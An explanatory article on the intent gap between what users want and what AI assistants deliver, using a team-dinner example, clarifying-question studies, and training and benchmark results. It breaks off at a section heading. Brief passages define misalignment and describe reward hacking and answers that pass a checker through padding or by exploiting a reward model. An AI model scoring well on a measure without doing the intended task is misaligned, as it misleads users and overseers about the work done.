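# Does improving model capability close the gap between what users want and what models produce?

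## What the gap is and how it is measured

An AI assistant built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, takes a request in ordinary language and responds with text, a program or an action such as booking a restaurant. Users often get something other than what they meant, although the model could have done what they meant. The intent gap is the difference between the output the user wanted and the output the model gave. "Intent" covers everything the user wants from a request, including what they left unsaid. "Capability" means how well a model does a task that is stated fully and correctly.

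Models have become much more capable. Developers have also given them longer context (they can read more text at once), better instruction following (they more reliably do what a request explicitly asks) and persistent memory (they retain information about a user across conversations). Researchers disagree about how much of the intent gap these changes close.

The specification gap is the part of a user's intent that the request leaves open. For example, a user might ask an assistant to "book somewhere for the team dinner on Thursday" and want a restaurant table for eight at about seven, within walking distance of the office and inside the company's spending limit, with a proper main course for the colleague who doesn't eat meat. The request specifies only the occasion and the day, so the other details make up the gap.

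### From the wish to the output

A user wants something and asks for it, the model infers an intent and produces an output, and later the user may want something different. A failure can occur at any of these steps. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book somewhere for a Thursday meal with colleagues. The user may forget to mention that one of them is vegetarian. The assistant may take "somewhere" to mean a meeting room with catering, or it may understand the request but pick a restaurant that closes on Thursdays. Even if the booking is right on Monday, three colleagues may drop out on Wednesday.

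The inference step is fairly new in everyday software. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) points out that users of older programs choose a specific operation, such as deleting a word, while users of an AI model describe an outcome and leave the model to work out the operations. The paper's example, "Write me a TODO app", leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. A request can also be ambiguous or wrong.

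Sometimes users haven't fully decided what they want. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of how AI systems handle what users want, has a category for things that users left open "whether deliberately or without considering it". Our user may not mind which cuisine it is. Or they may never have thought about cuisine and will discover a strong opinion when they see the word "sushi". In the second case, even a perfect model couldn't infer the user's preference beforehand, because it doesn't exist yet.

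Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the middle of the chain into a formula:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Here C is the conversation so far, I is a possible intent and R is a response. The inference factor, P(I | C), is the probability the model assigns to intent I given the conversation. The execution factor, P(R | I), is the probability that the model gives response R given that intent. The sum runs over all possible intents.

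Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant assigns 60% probability to the right reading (a restaurant table) and 40% to the catered meeting room, and that it produces an acceptable booking 90% of the time from the right reading and never from the wrong one. The user then gets a good result 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. Perfect execution would raise this to only 60%. Improving inference so that the right reading gets 90% probability would raise it to 81%, with execution unchanged.

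There is some evidence that failing to infer what a user means and lacking the knowledge to answer are separate problems. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) compared models' answers to ambiguous questions with and without the intended reading supplied. Gemini-2.5-Flash improved a lot when given the intended reading, so its difficulty had been in inferring it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved only a little because it lacked the facts to answer the questions under any reading.

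To get the formula, Liu and colleagues assume that the conversation affects the response only through the intent. I'd treat that as an approximation.

 

A cluttered conversation could make the work worse even when its purpose is clear. A model can also represent the right interpretation internally without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect whether a user wanted something recognised or evaluated. The probe was right every time on the small model Qwen-3B, but the model's default answer did not reflect the distinction. Three of the six models failed this way. So "inference" in the formula has to mean the interpretation the model acts on, which may differ from the best one it represents internally.

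C also needs a careful definition. A model produces each answer from its context window, the text it can read at once, which typically holds the conversation and any documents the user has attached. Persistent memory is stored outside that window. A statement such as "one colleague is vegetarian", saved in March, affects Thursday's booking only if the system retrieves it from storage and places it in the window. Longer context and persistent memory can therefore both add evidence about the intent. Better instruction following mostly helps with the part of the intent that the user has stated.

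### What a user may want

"What the user wants" has several meanings, and an assistant can satisfy one while failing another. Gabriel (2020) separates these meanings in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper from DeepMind.

An assistant that follows instructions does what the user tells it to do. Gabriel illustrates the risk with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, booking a karaoke booth on Thursday would satisfy the instruction "book somewhere". An assistant that follows intentions does what the user means. Gabriel thinks this may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Intentions can still be faulty, as when the user fully intends Thursday but has forgotten that half the team is away.

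Revealed preferences are the preferences a person's behaviour shows. If the last four team dinners were at the same steakhouse, the assistant might book it again. But many goals fit the same behaviour. The user may like steak, or the steakhouse may be the only place nearby that seats eight without a deposit. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, and that people with few opportunities may learn to want less. As a way to fix these problems, he considers informed preferences, which are what the user would want if they were rational and well informed.

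Interests are what is objectively good for the user. An early night without wine might be in everyone's interest, but an assistant that booked a juice bar for that reason would have missed the user's intent. Gabriel's last candidate is values, meaning what the system morally ought to do. He favours values because they can combine the user's direction with limits on harm to others.

The intent gap concerns what users intend, and their past behaviour is sometimes weak evidence of that. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that aligning a system with revealed preferences is not enough, though developers rely heavily on what people choose and click. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats all preferences as proxies for the values, norms and reasons from which people construct them.

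These distinctions matter in practice because the training method partly determines which target a system gets. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) says the AI literature often confuses Gabriel's targets, and gives the example of inferring a person's goals from observed behaviour. That method targets revealed preferences, even if its designers call them something else. Methods that try to remove cognitive biases come closer to informed preferences.

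### Trying and being able

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished whether an AI is trying to do what its user wants from whether it is able to. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called the first property "intent alignment".

Suppose the assistant books the steakhouse because it wrongly believes that the whole team loves steak. It is still aligned by Christiano's definition, because it was trying to do what the user wanted. Knowing the team better would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Much of the intent gap, including plain misreading, is therefore a failure of competence. A model that knows what the user wants but pursues something else is misaligned. This happens in reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measure of a task without doing what the measure's designers intended.

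It is hard to determine what a trained network is "trying" to do. An assistant that keeps booking steakhouses may have a false belief about the team, or training may have given it another goal, such as making bookings that confirm quickly, and the bookings look the same either way.

### Two answers to the question

On one view, understanding intent is a capability and improves along with a model's other capabilities. Someone who asks a chess program to win wants it to win, so a stronger program comes closer to doing what the user wants. A more capable model should also be better at recognizing that "team dinner" implies a table for the whole team, judging when a guess is too risky, and asking a clarifying question before it acts.

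*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) indirectly supports the first view. A judge scored 15 models on 400 scenarios, once for comprehension of a person's situation and once for reasoning about what that situation permits. (The benchmark calls the reasoning score "Capability", in its own sense of the word.) Every model scored lower on reasoning than on comprehension, but the drop was 28 to 37% for the four weakest models and 5% for the strongest, GPT-6.1-sol. The support is indirect because the benchmark tests reasoning about people's circumstances and only loosely tests how well models read requests.

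On the opposing view, some of the gap comes from causes that capability alone does not touch. One is missing information. If nobody has told the assistant about the vegetarian, it cannot deduce her. Liu and colleagues express this as conditional entropy, H(I | C), the uncertainty about the intent that remains after reading the conversation. If eight intents are equally likely given everything in C, the entropy is three bits, and the best possible reader picks the right one an eighth of the time. (They conclude that scaling up models cannot close the gap, which is a stronger claim.)

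Another cause is that what users want can change, so an assistant that understood a request correctly on Monday can still have the wrong booking by Thursday. A third cause is training. Liu and colleagues argue that when training favours answers that look helpful and penalises evasive ones, it is rational for a model to assume a typical user and answer at once. A more capable model trained with the same incentives might still guess what the user wants, but more fluently.

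The information argument is sound for a fixed conversation, but a model can add the missing information to C by asking a question such as "Any dietary requirements?" Whether better capability closes the gap therefore depends partly on how far current models still are from the best possible guess, and partly on whether they ask when guessing isn't good enough.

### Absolute and relative gaps

Researchers often measure a model's success on fully stated requests and again on incomplete ones. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 60% and another from 60% to 40%. The stronger model has the larger absolute gap, 30 points compared with 20, but the relative gaps are equal because both models lost a third of their score.

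This follows from the formula because, if a wrong reading never leads to an acceptable result, success is execution multiplied by the chance of the right reading. Both models here have a two-thirds chance of reading the request correctly and differ only in execution. The stronger model succeeds more often (60% against 40%) but is no better at working out what the user meant. The relative gap is the better measure of whether capability improves inference, though the final success rate matters more to someone who needs a table.

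Real results disagree in the same way. Liu and colleagues had simulated users either state a task in full or reveal it over several turns:

| Model | Stated in full | Revealed over turns | Points lost | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 33.3 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 33.9 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 44.2 | 48% |

DeepSeek's model lost slightly more points than GPT-4o-mini but a slightly smaller share of its score. GPT-5.2 lost the most by both measures. Liu and colleagues also report a nearly constant relative loss of about 60% across models, based on a reanalysis of earlier results. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own table, and it looks more like the share of the score that the models kept.

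### How researchers measure the gap

The most direct method is to ask users. In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) had people pick disappointing responses from their recent ChatGPT conversations and label each with one or more of seven complaints. After filtering, the data covered 94 users and 377 responses, all from GPT-3.5.

In this study by Kim and colleagues, misread intent accounted for 32% of complaint labels (168 of 522) and applied to about 45% of the disappointing responses (168 of 377). The study is the source of the claim that misread intent accounts for 32% of unsatisfactory responses, which confuses the share of labels with the share of responses. Neither percentage measures how often ChatGPT misread people in general, because participants submitted only conversations that had gone wrong. The label was also broad. It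 covered failures to reflect the user's "intent, instruction, or context", so it included cases where the model ignored an explicit instruction. Intent was the most frequent complaint, but users rated inaccurate information as more severe (6.5 against 5.6 out of 10). The percentages are outdated because the model is old, but the distinction between frequency and severity is still useful.

A deeper weakness of ratings is that they record how an answer looks to the user at the time. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more satisfied with hallucinated (made-up) answers than with refusals. A user who wants a vegetarian main course would probably rate a confident confirmation well until they arrived on Thursday evening and found that the restaurant had none.

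Researchers can also study users' follow-up messages instead of using a questionnaire. *WildFeedback* (2024) classifies signs of dissatisfaction in these messages, with a label for users who imply that the response did not address their intent at all. This works on ordinary conversations, but it misses people who give up without complaining, and Kim and colleagues found that users often did nothing about a disappointing answer.

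Simulated users are cheaper than real ones. In τ-bench, for example, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a second language model is given a goal and plays the customer in a conversation with the assistant under test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on τ-bench. The simulators created an "easy mode" that inflated success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback while real people expressed measured dissatisfaction. The benchmark's rule-based score was also unrelated to the quality people perceived.

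*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a less uniform bias. Tests with simulated users overestimated assistants' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two assistants may reflect the choice of simulator.

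Researchers can also measure the gap by removing a detail from a complete request and checking whether the output still meets the original need. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) did this with deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Removing a single key detail reduced coverage of the original need for a large proportion of queries, with no sign of more hallucination among cited claims. That pattern points to an intent gap rather than a general loss of accuracy. Removing limits on scope did substantial damage, while removing the user's preferences usually did less, often too little to be statistically significant.

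When researchers hide a requirement, they know the right answer, but they also choose what to hide, and a real user may care about something else. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) applies this method to classic planning puzzles, with the goals written as formal statements. Across four puzzle domains, the open model Gemma-4-26B identified between 33% and 49% of the hidden goals. These goals involve things like stacks of blocks and delivery trucks, and a program can check them exactly, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how well a model would work out what someone wants for dinner.

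## What a request leaves unsaid

Almost nobody writes out everything they want. Spelling out every detail of a team dinner can take as much effort as booking it, so people write one line and rely on the reader to fill in the rest. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a principle of least effort. It isn't specific to AI, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats missing detail as a common feature of human language. Users sometimes supply the rest over several messages, which creates other problems.

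Users also leave out what they think the assistant already knows. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* gives the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer always pays rent by credit card and expects a payment at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the checking account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

Other details go missing because the user doesn't know that they matter. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of workplace and programming tasks with details removed, observes that users may not know which details a complex task needs. Our user may not know that restaurants want a deposit for a table of eight. Developers have the same trouble when they write a prompt, the standing instructions for a model inside their product. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers start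 with a short prompt, watch for bad outputs and add a line for each one they notice. A developer who tests a travel assistant on a few domestic trips may never think to add a reminder about visas.

In all these cases the user wants something definite but hasn't said it. Other users haven't decided what they want, like the one who discovers an opinion about sushi only on seeing the word. Liu and colleagues mention users who start with vague or inconsistent goals, but their formula sums over possible intents on the assumption that one of them is the true one. That assumption fails for undecided users because they have no settled intent, so more information about them wouldn't reveal one.

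An undecided user needs help deciding, such as a few specific restaurants to react to. That help also influences the choice, since someone who sees two Thai places and one Italian may well end up eating Thai. A direct question can backfire, because the user may make up an answer to get past the question, and the assistant will then treat "Italian, I suppose" as a firm requirement.

### The limit on guessing

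Suppose that the user has decided, and that the assistant has nothing to go on except "book somewhere for the team dinner on Thursday". Imagine a hundred users in similar offices who send exactly that message. Fifty of them want an ordinary restaurant table, 25 want a private room, 15 want a bar that serves food and 10 want a meeting room with catering. The assistant can't tell which of the hundred it is dealing with. Its uncertainty, in bits, is

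$$H = 0.5\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.5} + 0.25\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.25} + 0.15\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.15} + 0.10\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.10} \approx 1.74$$

Four equally likely readings would give two bits. If the assistant always books an ordinary table, it is right for half of the users, and no other policy does better. If it picks reading *i* with probability $q_i$, and users want that reading with probability $p_i$, its success rate is $\sum_i q_i p_i$. This is a weighted average of the four probabilities $p_i$, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is one half.

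With this evidence, therefore, even the most capable model can't expect to guess right more than half the time. A weak model can easily do worse. If it takes "team dinner" to imply a private room, it is right a quarter of the time. A better grasp of how people talk about dinners could double that rate, but the model would then need more evidence to improve its guesses further.

The assistant might get more evidence by asking, "Just an ordinary restaurant table?" Of a hundred users, fifty say yes and get one. The other fifty say no, and the assistant's best guess for them is now the private room, which suits 25 of them. The assistant is therefore right for 75 of the hundred users. The answer supplies one bit of information and leaves about 0.74 bits of uncertainty on average.

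The choice of question matters too. If the assistant asks, "Do you want catering in the office?", it satisfies the ten users who say yes. It books a table for the other ninety, which is right for fifty of them, so it satisfies 60% in all. With these numbers, a yes-or-no question reaches 75% only if it separates the two most likely readings. An open question such as "What sort of place?" could settle everything at once if the user takes the time to answer it properly.

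### When a question is worth asking

Asking the user a question is worthwhile when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of interrupting. Pu and colleagues state this rule for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The drawbacks they count are the interruption itself, the delay while the agent waits for an answer, and the trust users lose in a system that asks too much.

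For the dinner, let L be the cost of a wrong booking to the user and c the cost of answering a question. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.5L. Asking first has an expected cost of 0.25L + c. The question is worth asking if

$$0.25\,L > c$$

If a wrong booking takes forty minutes to sort out, the question saves ten minutes on average and is worth a minute of the user's time. If the user can change the booking in two minutes, the question saves only thirty seconds on average, and the assistant should guess. The assistant is equally unsure in both cases, so asking whenever it is unsure would waste a lot of people's time.

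The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, write this as a bound:

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

V(t) is the value of the missing information at time t, and C(t) is the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. Gulati and colleagues removed information from 84 tasks and inserted it at fixed points in the run, whether or not the model had asked for it, to measure how fast its value falls in practice.

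On one set of short tasks with software tools, supplying a missing goal helped much more when it came early. Models that never received the goal succeeded on 40% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. This rose to 78% when they received it a tenth of the way through, close to the 80% they achieved with complete instructions. When they received it 30% of the way through, the success rate was only 50%, and receiving it 70% of the way through did not help. Missing details about which data to use still helped somewhat if supplied by roughly the midpoint.

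In Gulati and colleagues' programming tasks, supplying a missing rule 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%, which contradicts their claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Some of the groups are small, with as few as five combinations of task and model, so I trust the early drop in the value of clarifying goals more than the exact percentages. An assistant should at least find out what it is supposed to produce before it starts.

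### Better guesses, for most people

A stronger model can get closer to the ceiling by better predicting what people usually mean. Yang and colleagues tested this with 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only some of the requirements, and automatic checks measured how often the outputs met each one. Omitting a requirement reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

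The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements to that standard, about a fifth more than the smaller Llama-3.3-70B. The type of requirement made a bigger difference than the model. Models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under particular conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. This roughly fits the limit on guessing, because most readers like a summary at the top, while the need for a weather warning depends on the trip.

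Model updates can make these guesses less accurate. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the later of two 2024 versions of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the earlier one to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. These guesses seem to be defaults learned in training more than inferences about a particular user, and a new model may have different defaults.

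People aren't very good at spotting which requirements they need to state, either. Yang and colleagues took requirements from developers' existing prompts and found that models met 65.2% of them even when they were left unstated. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because GPT-4o's average accuracy fell to 85.0% when a prompt contained 19 requirements. All of these models are old now, so the percentages probably understate what current ones can guess.

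Guessing better what most people want doesn't help a user who wants something unusual. An assistant that has the exact dinner probabilities could pick a reading at random in proportion to them. It would be right 34.5% of the time overall (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10²) and would satisfy one in ten of the users who want a catered meeting room. If it always picked the most likely reading instead, it would be right 50% of the time overall but would never satisfy those users.

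Liu and colleagues similarly argue that when a request leaves a lot open, a model relies on what it learned about the average user, and that a larger model learns that average more precisely. Greater capability might therefore not help an unusual user. It still could, though, because a stronger model may also detect small clues in the wording or the situation that a weaker one misses, and those clues can distinguish the unusual user from the rest.

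### Evidence, alternatives and reversible choices

Some of those clues are in the assistant's surroundings. An assistant with access to the office calendar can count the people invited for Thursday instead of asking how many are coming. Persistent memory may contain other clues, such as a note about last year's dinner.

Programming is a good test of this because an agent can look for missing details in the existing code. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 reports of problems in open-source software, removing much of the detail. Coding agents then worked from the full report, the short version alone, or the short version with an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full report.

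Asking questions helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Coding skill doesn't explain all of the variation, because Claude Haiku 3.5 was weaker at coding than Claude Sonnet 3.5 but recovered a similar share of its full-report performance.

The Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't learn from it. Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per task and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Qwen tended to ask immediately, including about things it could have looked up.

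An agent can also discover what is missing by exploring. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid several necessary details in each database and programming task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had just the text of the request. A phrase like "overcrowded schools" looks clear until the agent finds that nothing in the database defines "overcrowded". Questions at the very start would miss many such gaps, which conflicts somewhat with the advice to ask early. A reasonable compromise is to explore first and ask before building anything.

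When asking is awkward, the assistant can offer several versions. In the dinner example, proposing a table and a private room would include what the user wants 75% of the time, and adding the bar would raise this to 90%. The user has more to read, but the approach works well for drafts and designs, and it gives an undecided user something to react to. It works less well for actions such as booking a restaurant, where the user wants only one booking.

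When a request calls for an action, the assistant can choose one that is easy to undo. Booking a table with free cancellation instead of one with a deposit makes a mistake cost less, though it doesn't make the booking more likely to be right. This lowers L in the rule above and so reduces the need for a question. It works only if the assistant also tells the user what it assumed, since a user can't correct an assumption they don't know about.

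### Whether models ask

To ask for clarification at the right moment, a model must notice that something is missing and then act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested these two abilities separately in ten models, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because there are several film versions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to answer, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

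This probably overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, since many of them also labeled clear questions ambiguous. In the answering task, the models were also instructed to answer. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were much less capable than the best ones available when the study appeared.

There is better evidence of progress within one family of models. In another of Vijayvargiya and colleagues' tests, agents received either a full or a shortened report and could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked no questions on 81% of the shortened reports, and its successor Sonnet 4 asked none on 44%. With stronger encouragement to ask, Sonnet 4 asked none on only 18% of the shortened reports, and it asked questions on just 3% of the full ones. But models of similar capability can behave very differently. Qwen 3 Coder matches Sonnet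 4 on the standard version of these programming tasks, yet it never asked a question under any of the instructions.

Pu and colleagues found the same kind of variation among newer models. Their tool-use tasks gave the following results, with success again meaning at least one good attempt out of three:

| Model | Complete request | Details missing | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
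| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The three scores are 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these three models could complete. They also deliberately included many tasks that models couldn't do without the missing detail. The table therefore shows how much models can recover by asking questions, but it is weak evidence of how often real requests go wrong. GPT-5.2 asked most often but gained less than half as much per question as Sonnet 4.5 did.

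Models ask fewer questions when their instructions indicate that interruptions would burden the user. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when the instructions described a user waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It also completed less of the work in the second case. Models should ask less when interruptions are more disruptive, but this one had to learn from its instructions how disruptive a question would be.

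A figure for how often a model asks questions means little without the setting. Two studies used workplace tasks from the same benchmark, TheAgentCompany. Pu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%, while Gulati and colleagues report 52%, 23% and 0%. The studies selected different tasks, and perhaps gave different instructions, and those differences were enough to change whether Sonnet asked in most attempts or in fewer than a quarter.

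The models also asked too late. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 put its first question 43% of the way through the work on average, and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. In the experiments with inserted information, a missing goal supplied that late had lost most of its value.

Trinh and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on 300 tasks, each with three to five hidden gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. On programming tasks, both models fell from a little under 70%, Claude to 9% and GPT-5.4 to 1%.

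These drops look so large partly because of the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. A model with a 60% chance of finding each of four independent gaps would find all four in only 13% of attempts. The share of gaps that a model asked about is a fairer measure of its judgement. GPT-5.4 asked about 23% of the gaps in database tasks and 27% in programming tasks, while Opus 4.6 asked about 61% and 35%. Both models still failed to ask about many gaps, though they could solve most of the tasks with full information. Both now have successors, which may do better.

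### Using the answer

Asking a good question helps little if the model mishandles the reply. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, models sometimes did better and sometimes worse when they had to ask about a simulated user's hidden goals. Gemma-4-26B's rate of fully correct answers rose from 13% to 42% on block-stacking puzzles, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers. The simulated user occasionally gave false or confusing replies, and both models more often added goals the user didn't have after reading the replies.

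In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They used a probe on the models' internal activations to detect when a conversation lacked necessary information, and had the models ask for clarification in those cases. The success rate came within 0.08 of the rate achieved when the true labels determined when to ask, so better detection alone would have added little. Yet using the probe didn't reliably beat letting the models answer as usual. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to how models use a clarification.

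In nearly all of these experiments, a language model or a script supplied the missing detail, so there was a definite answer to find. This is a reasonable imitation of a user who forgot to mention something. It is much less informative about users who haven't decided what they want, who might not be able to answer even a good question.

### What training rewards

Training may explain why a model that can detect a gap still answers at once. Suppose a rater sees only the assistant's first reply and gives one point for a correct booking and none for anything else. In the dinner example, a guess scores half a point on average and a question scores nothing. Even with twenty equally likely readings, a guess averages 0.05 points, which is still more than a question scores. A model trained this way should learn never to ask, and a more capable model should learn this more thoroughly. If the rater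 instead scores the booking at the end of the conversation, asking one question scores 0.75 points minus whatever the rater deducts for the interruption.

Su and Cardie say rewards of the first kind kept the models they tested from asking questions, but they didn't train any models to check. GPT-5.2 asks questions often, so its training incentives, whatever they were, didn't suppress asking everywhere. Commercial developers don't publish enough about their rewards to settle the matter.

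There is some direct evidence that different rewards change the behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and completed more of the tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests it had learned something more general than which questions to ask about databases.

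Under such a reward scheme, asking a question increases the model's reward on average (leaving the final reward aside) if the question has more than a 25% chance of identifying a real gap. At 25%, the expected gain (0.3 × 0.25) equals the expected penalty (0.1 × 0.75). A model that followed this rule closely could try the user's patience with up to three useless questions for each useful one. For programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) instead measures which kinds of missing information most affect success and trains the model to ask about those. That comes closer to asking only questions that are worth the user's effort, though the effort still depends on who has to answer.

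## Better instruction following

A careful user planning a dinner might ask for a table for eight at seven on Thursday, within ten minutes' walk of the office, at under £40 a head, with a proper vegetarian main course. The assistant has little to infer, but it has to meet every requirement at once. Models have become much better at this. However, a model that follows a request's wording closely will do so even when the user has chosen the wrong words.

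### How models learn to follow instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. That objective doesn't reward helping anyone. A model at this stage may follow "Suggest a restaurant for a team dinner" with a similar request, because the line could easily come from a list of requests on a web page.

Developers start by training the model on demonstrations, in which people write good answers to many kinds of request and the model learns to predict those answers. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an early success called FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). After training on more than 60 tasks, each with a plain-language instruction, FLAN beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds FLAN hadn't been trained on.

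Writing demonstrations is slow, and people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. So the next step uses comparisons. Raters see several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices, usually through this formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

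If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted split is even. If A scores one point higher, the prediction is that 73% of raters will prefer it. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, since otherwise it may learn to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates.

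OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback to make InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

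The small model almost certainly knew less than the large one, so its advantage must have come from producing the kind of answer people wanted. The drop from 85% to 71% supports this. A few examples reduced GPT-3's disadvantage without changing its parameters, so GPT-3 could already write better answers than it gave by default. In 2022, increasing size alone was a poor way to make models do what users wanted. The comparison doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because only one of the models compared had the training. The raters also hadn't sent the requests themselves, so they had to guess what users meant, as the model did, and a model trained on their choices learns those guesses.

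A program can check whether an answer follows some instructions, without a rater. For example, it can check whether an answer has more than 400 words, and developers can use the result as the reward. The model writes many answers, the program passes or fails each one, and training reinforces the ones that pass. This is cheap, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But 400 words of padding would also pass, and no simple program can tell whether a main course is a "proper" one.

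A checklist can cover less mechanical requirements. *AdvancedIF* (2025) introduced a training method that generates a list of criteria for each complex instruction, trains a verifier model to judge answers against the list, and rewards the language model accordingly. Kutomanov reports that this raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the accompanying benchmark by 6.7 points. The gain is modest, and the method again relies on a judge that can make mistakes.

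### What the tests check

The standard early test is IFEval, from 2023. It has about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a word that must appear three times. The scoring is reliable, but the instructions are unlike most of what people ask for.

High scores on it can also be fragile. Kutomanov describes a later version that presents each task in several close variants, some reworded and some with a distracting addition, and gives credit only if the model passes them all. Scores fell by as much as 61.8% of their original value. GPT-5 had the smallest drop, at 18.3%. Some drop is inevitable when a model must pass every variant to get credit, but a user who happens to choose a wording the model fails on still gets a bad answer.

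*AdvancedIF* is closer to ordinary use. Experts wrote 1,645 conversations, covering complex single requests, requirements that carry over several turns, and standing instructions from a developer. Each has a checklist of up to 20 criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The best result in Kutomanov's survey is 77.9%, for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. GPT-5 now has several successors, which probably do better.

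Models do much worse on the instructions companies give agents. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on long instructions from real applications, which mix rules about format, tools and content with rules that apply only under certain conditions. According to Kutomanov, even the best model completely followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. *AGENTIF* found that every model's rate of complete success was close to zero when the instructions ran past 6,000 words.

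Scores also depend on whether a program or a language model checks the answers. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested models on up to ten IFEval-style instructions at once. With ten, a language model judge passed 66% of the answers, while a program passed 21%. AdvancedIF also uses a language model judge, so its scores may be too high as well. The error is probably smaller there, because language models are bad at counting characters but somewhat better at telling whether an answer covers a topic.

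### Many instructions at once

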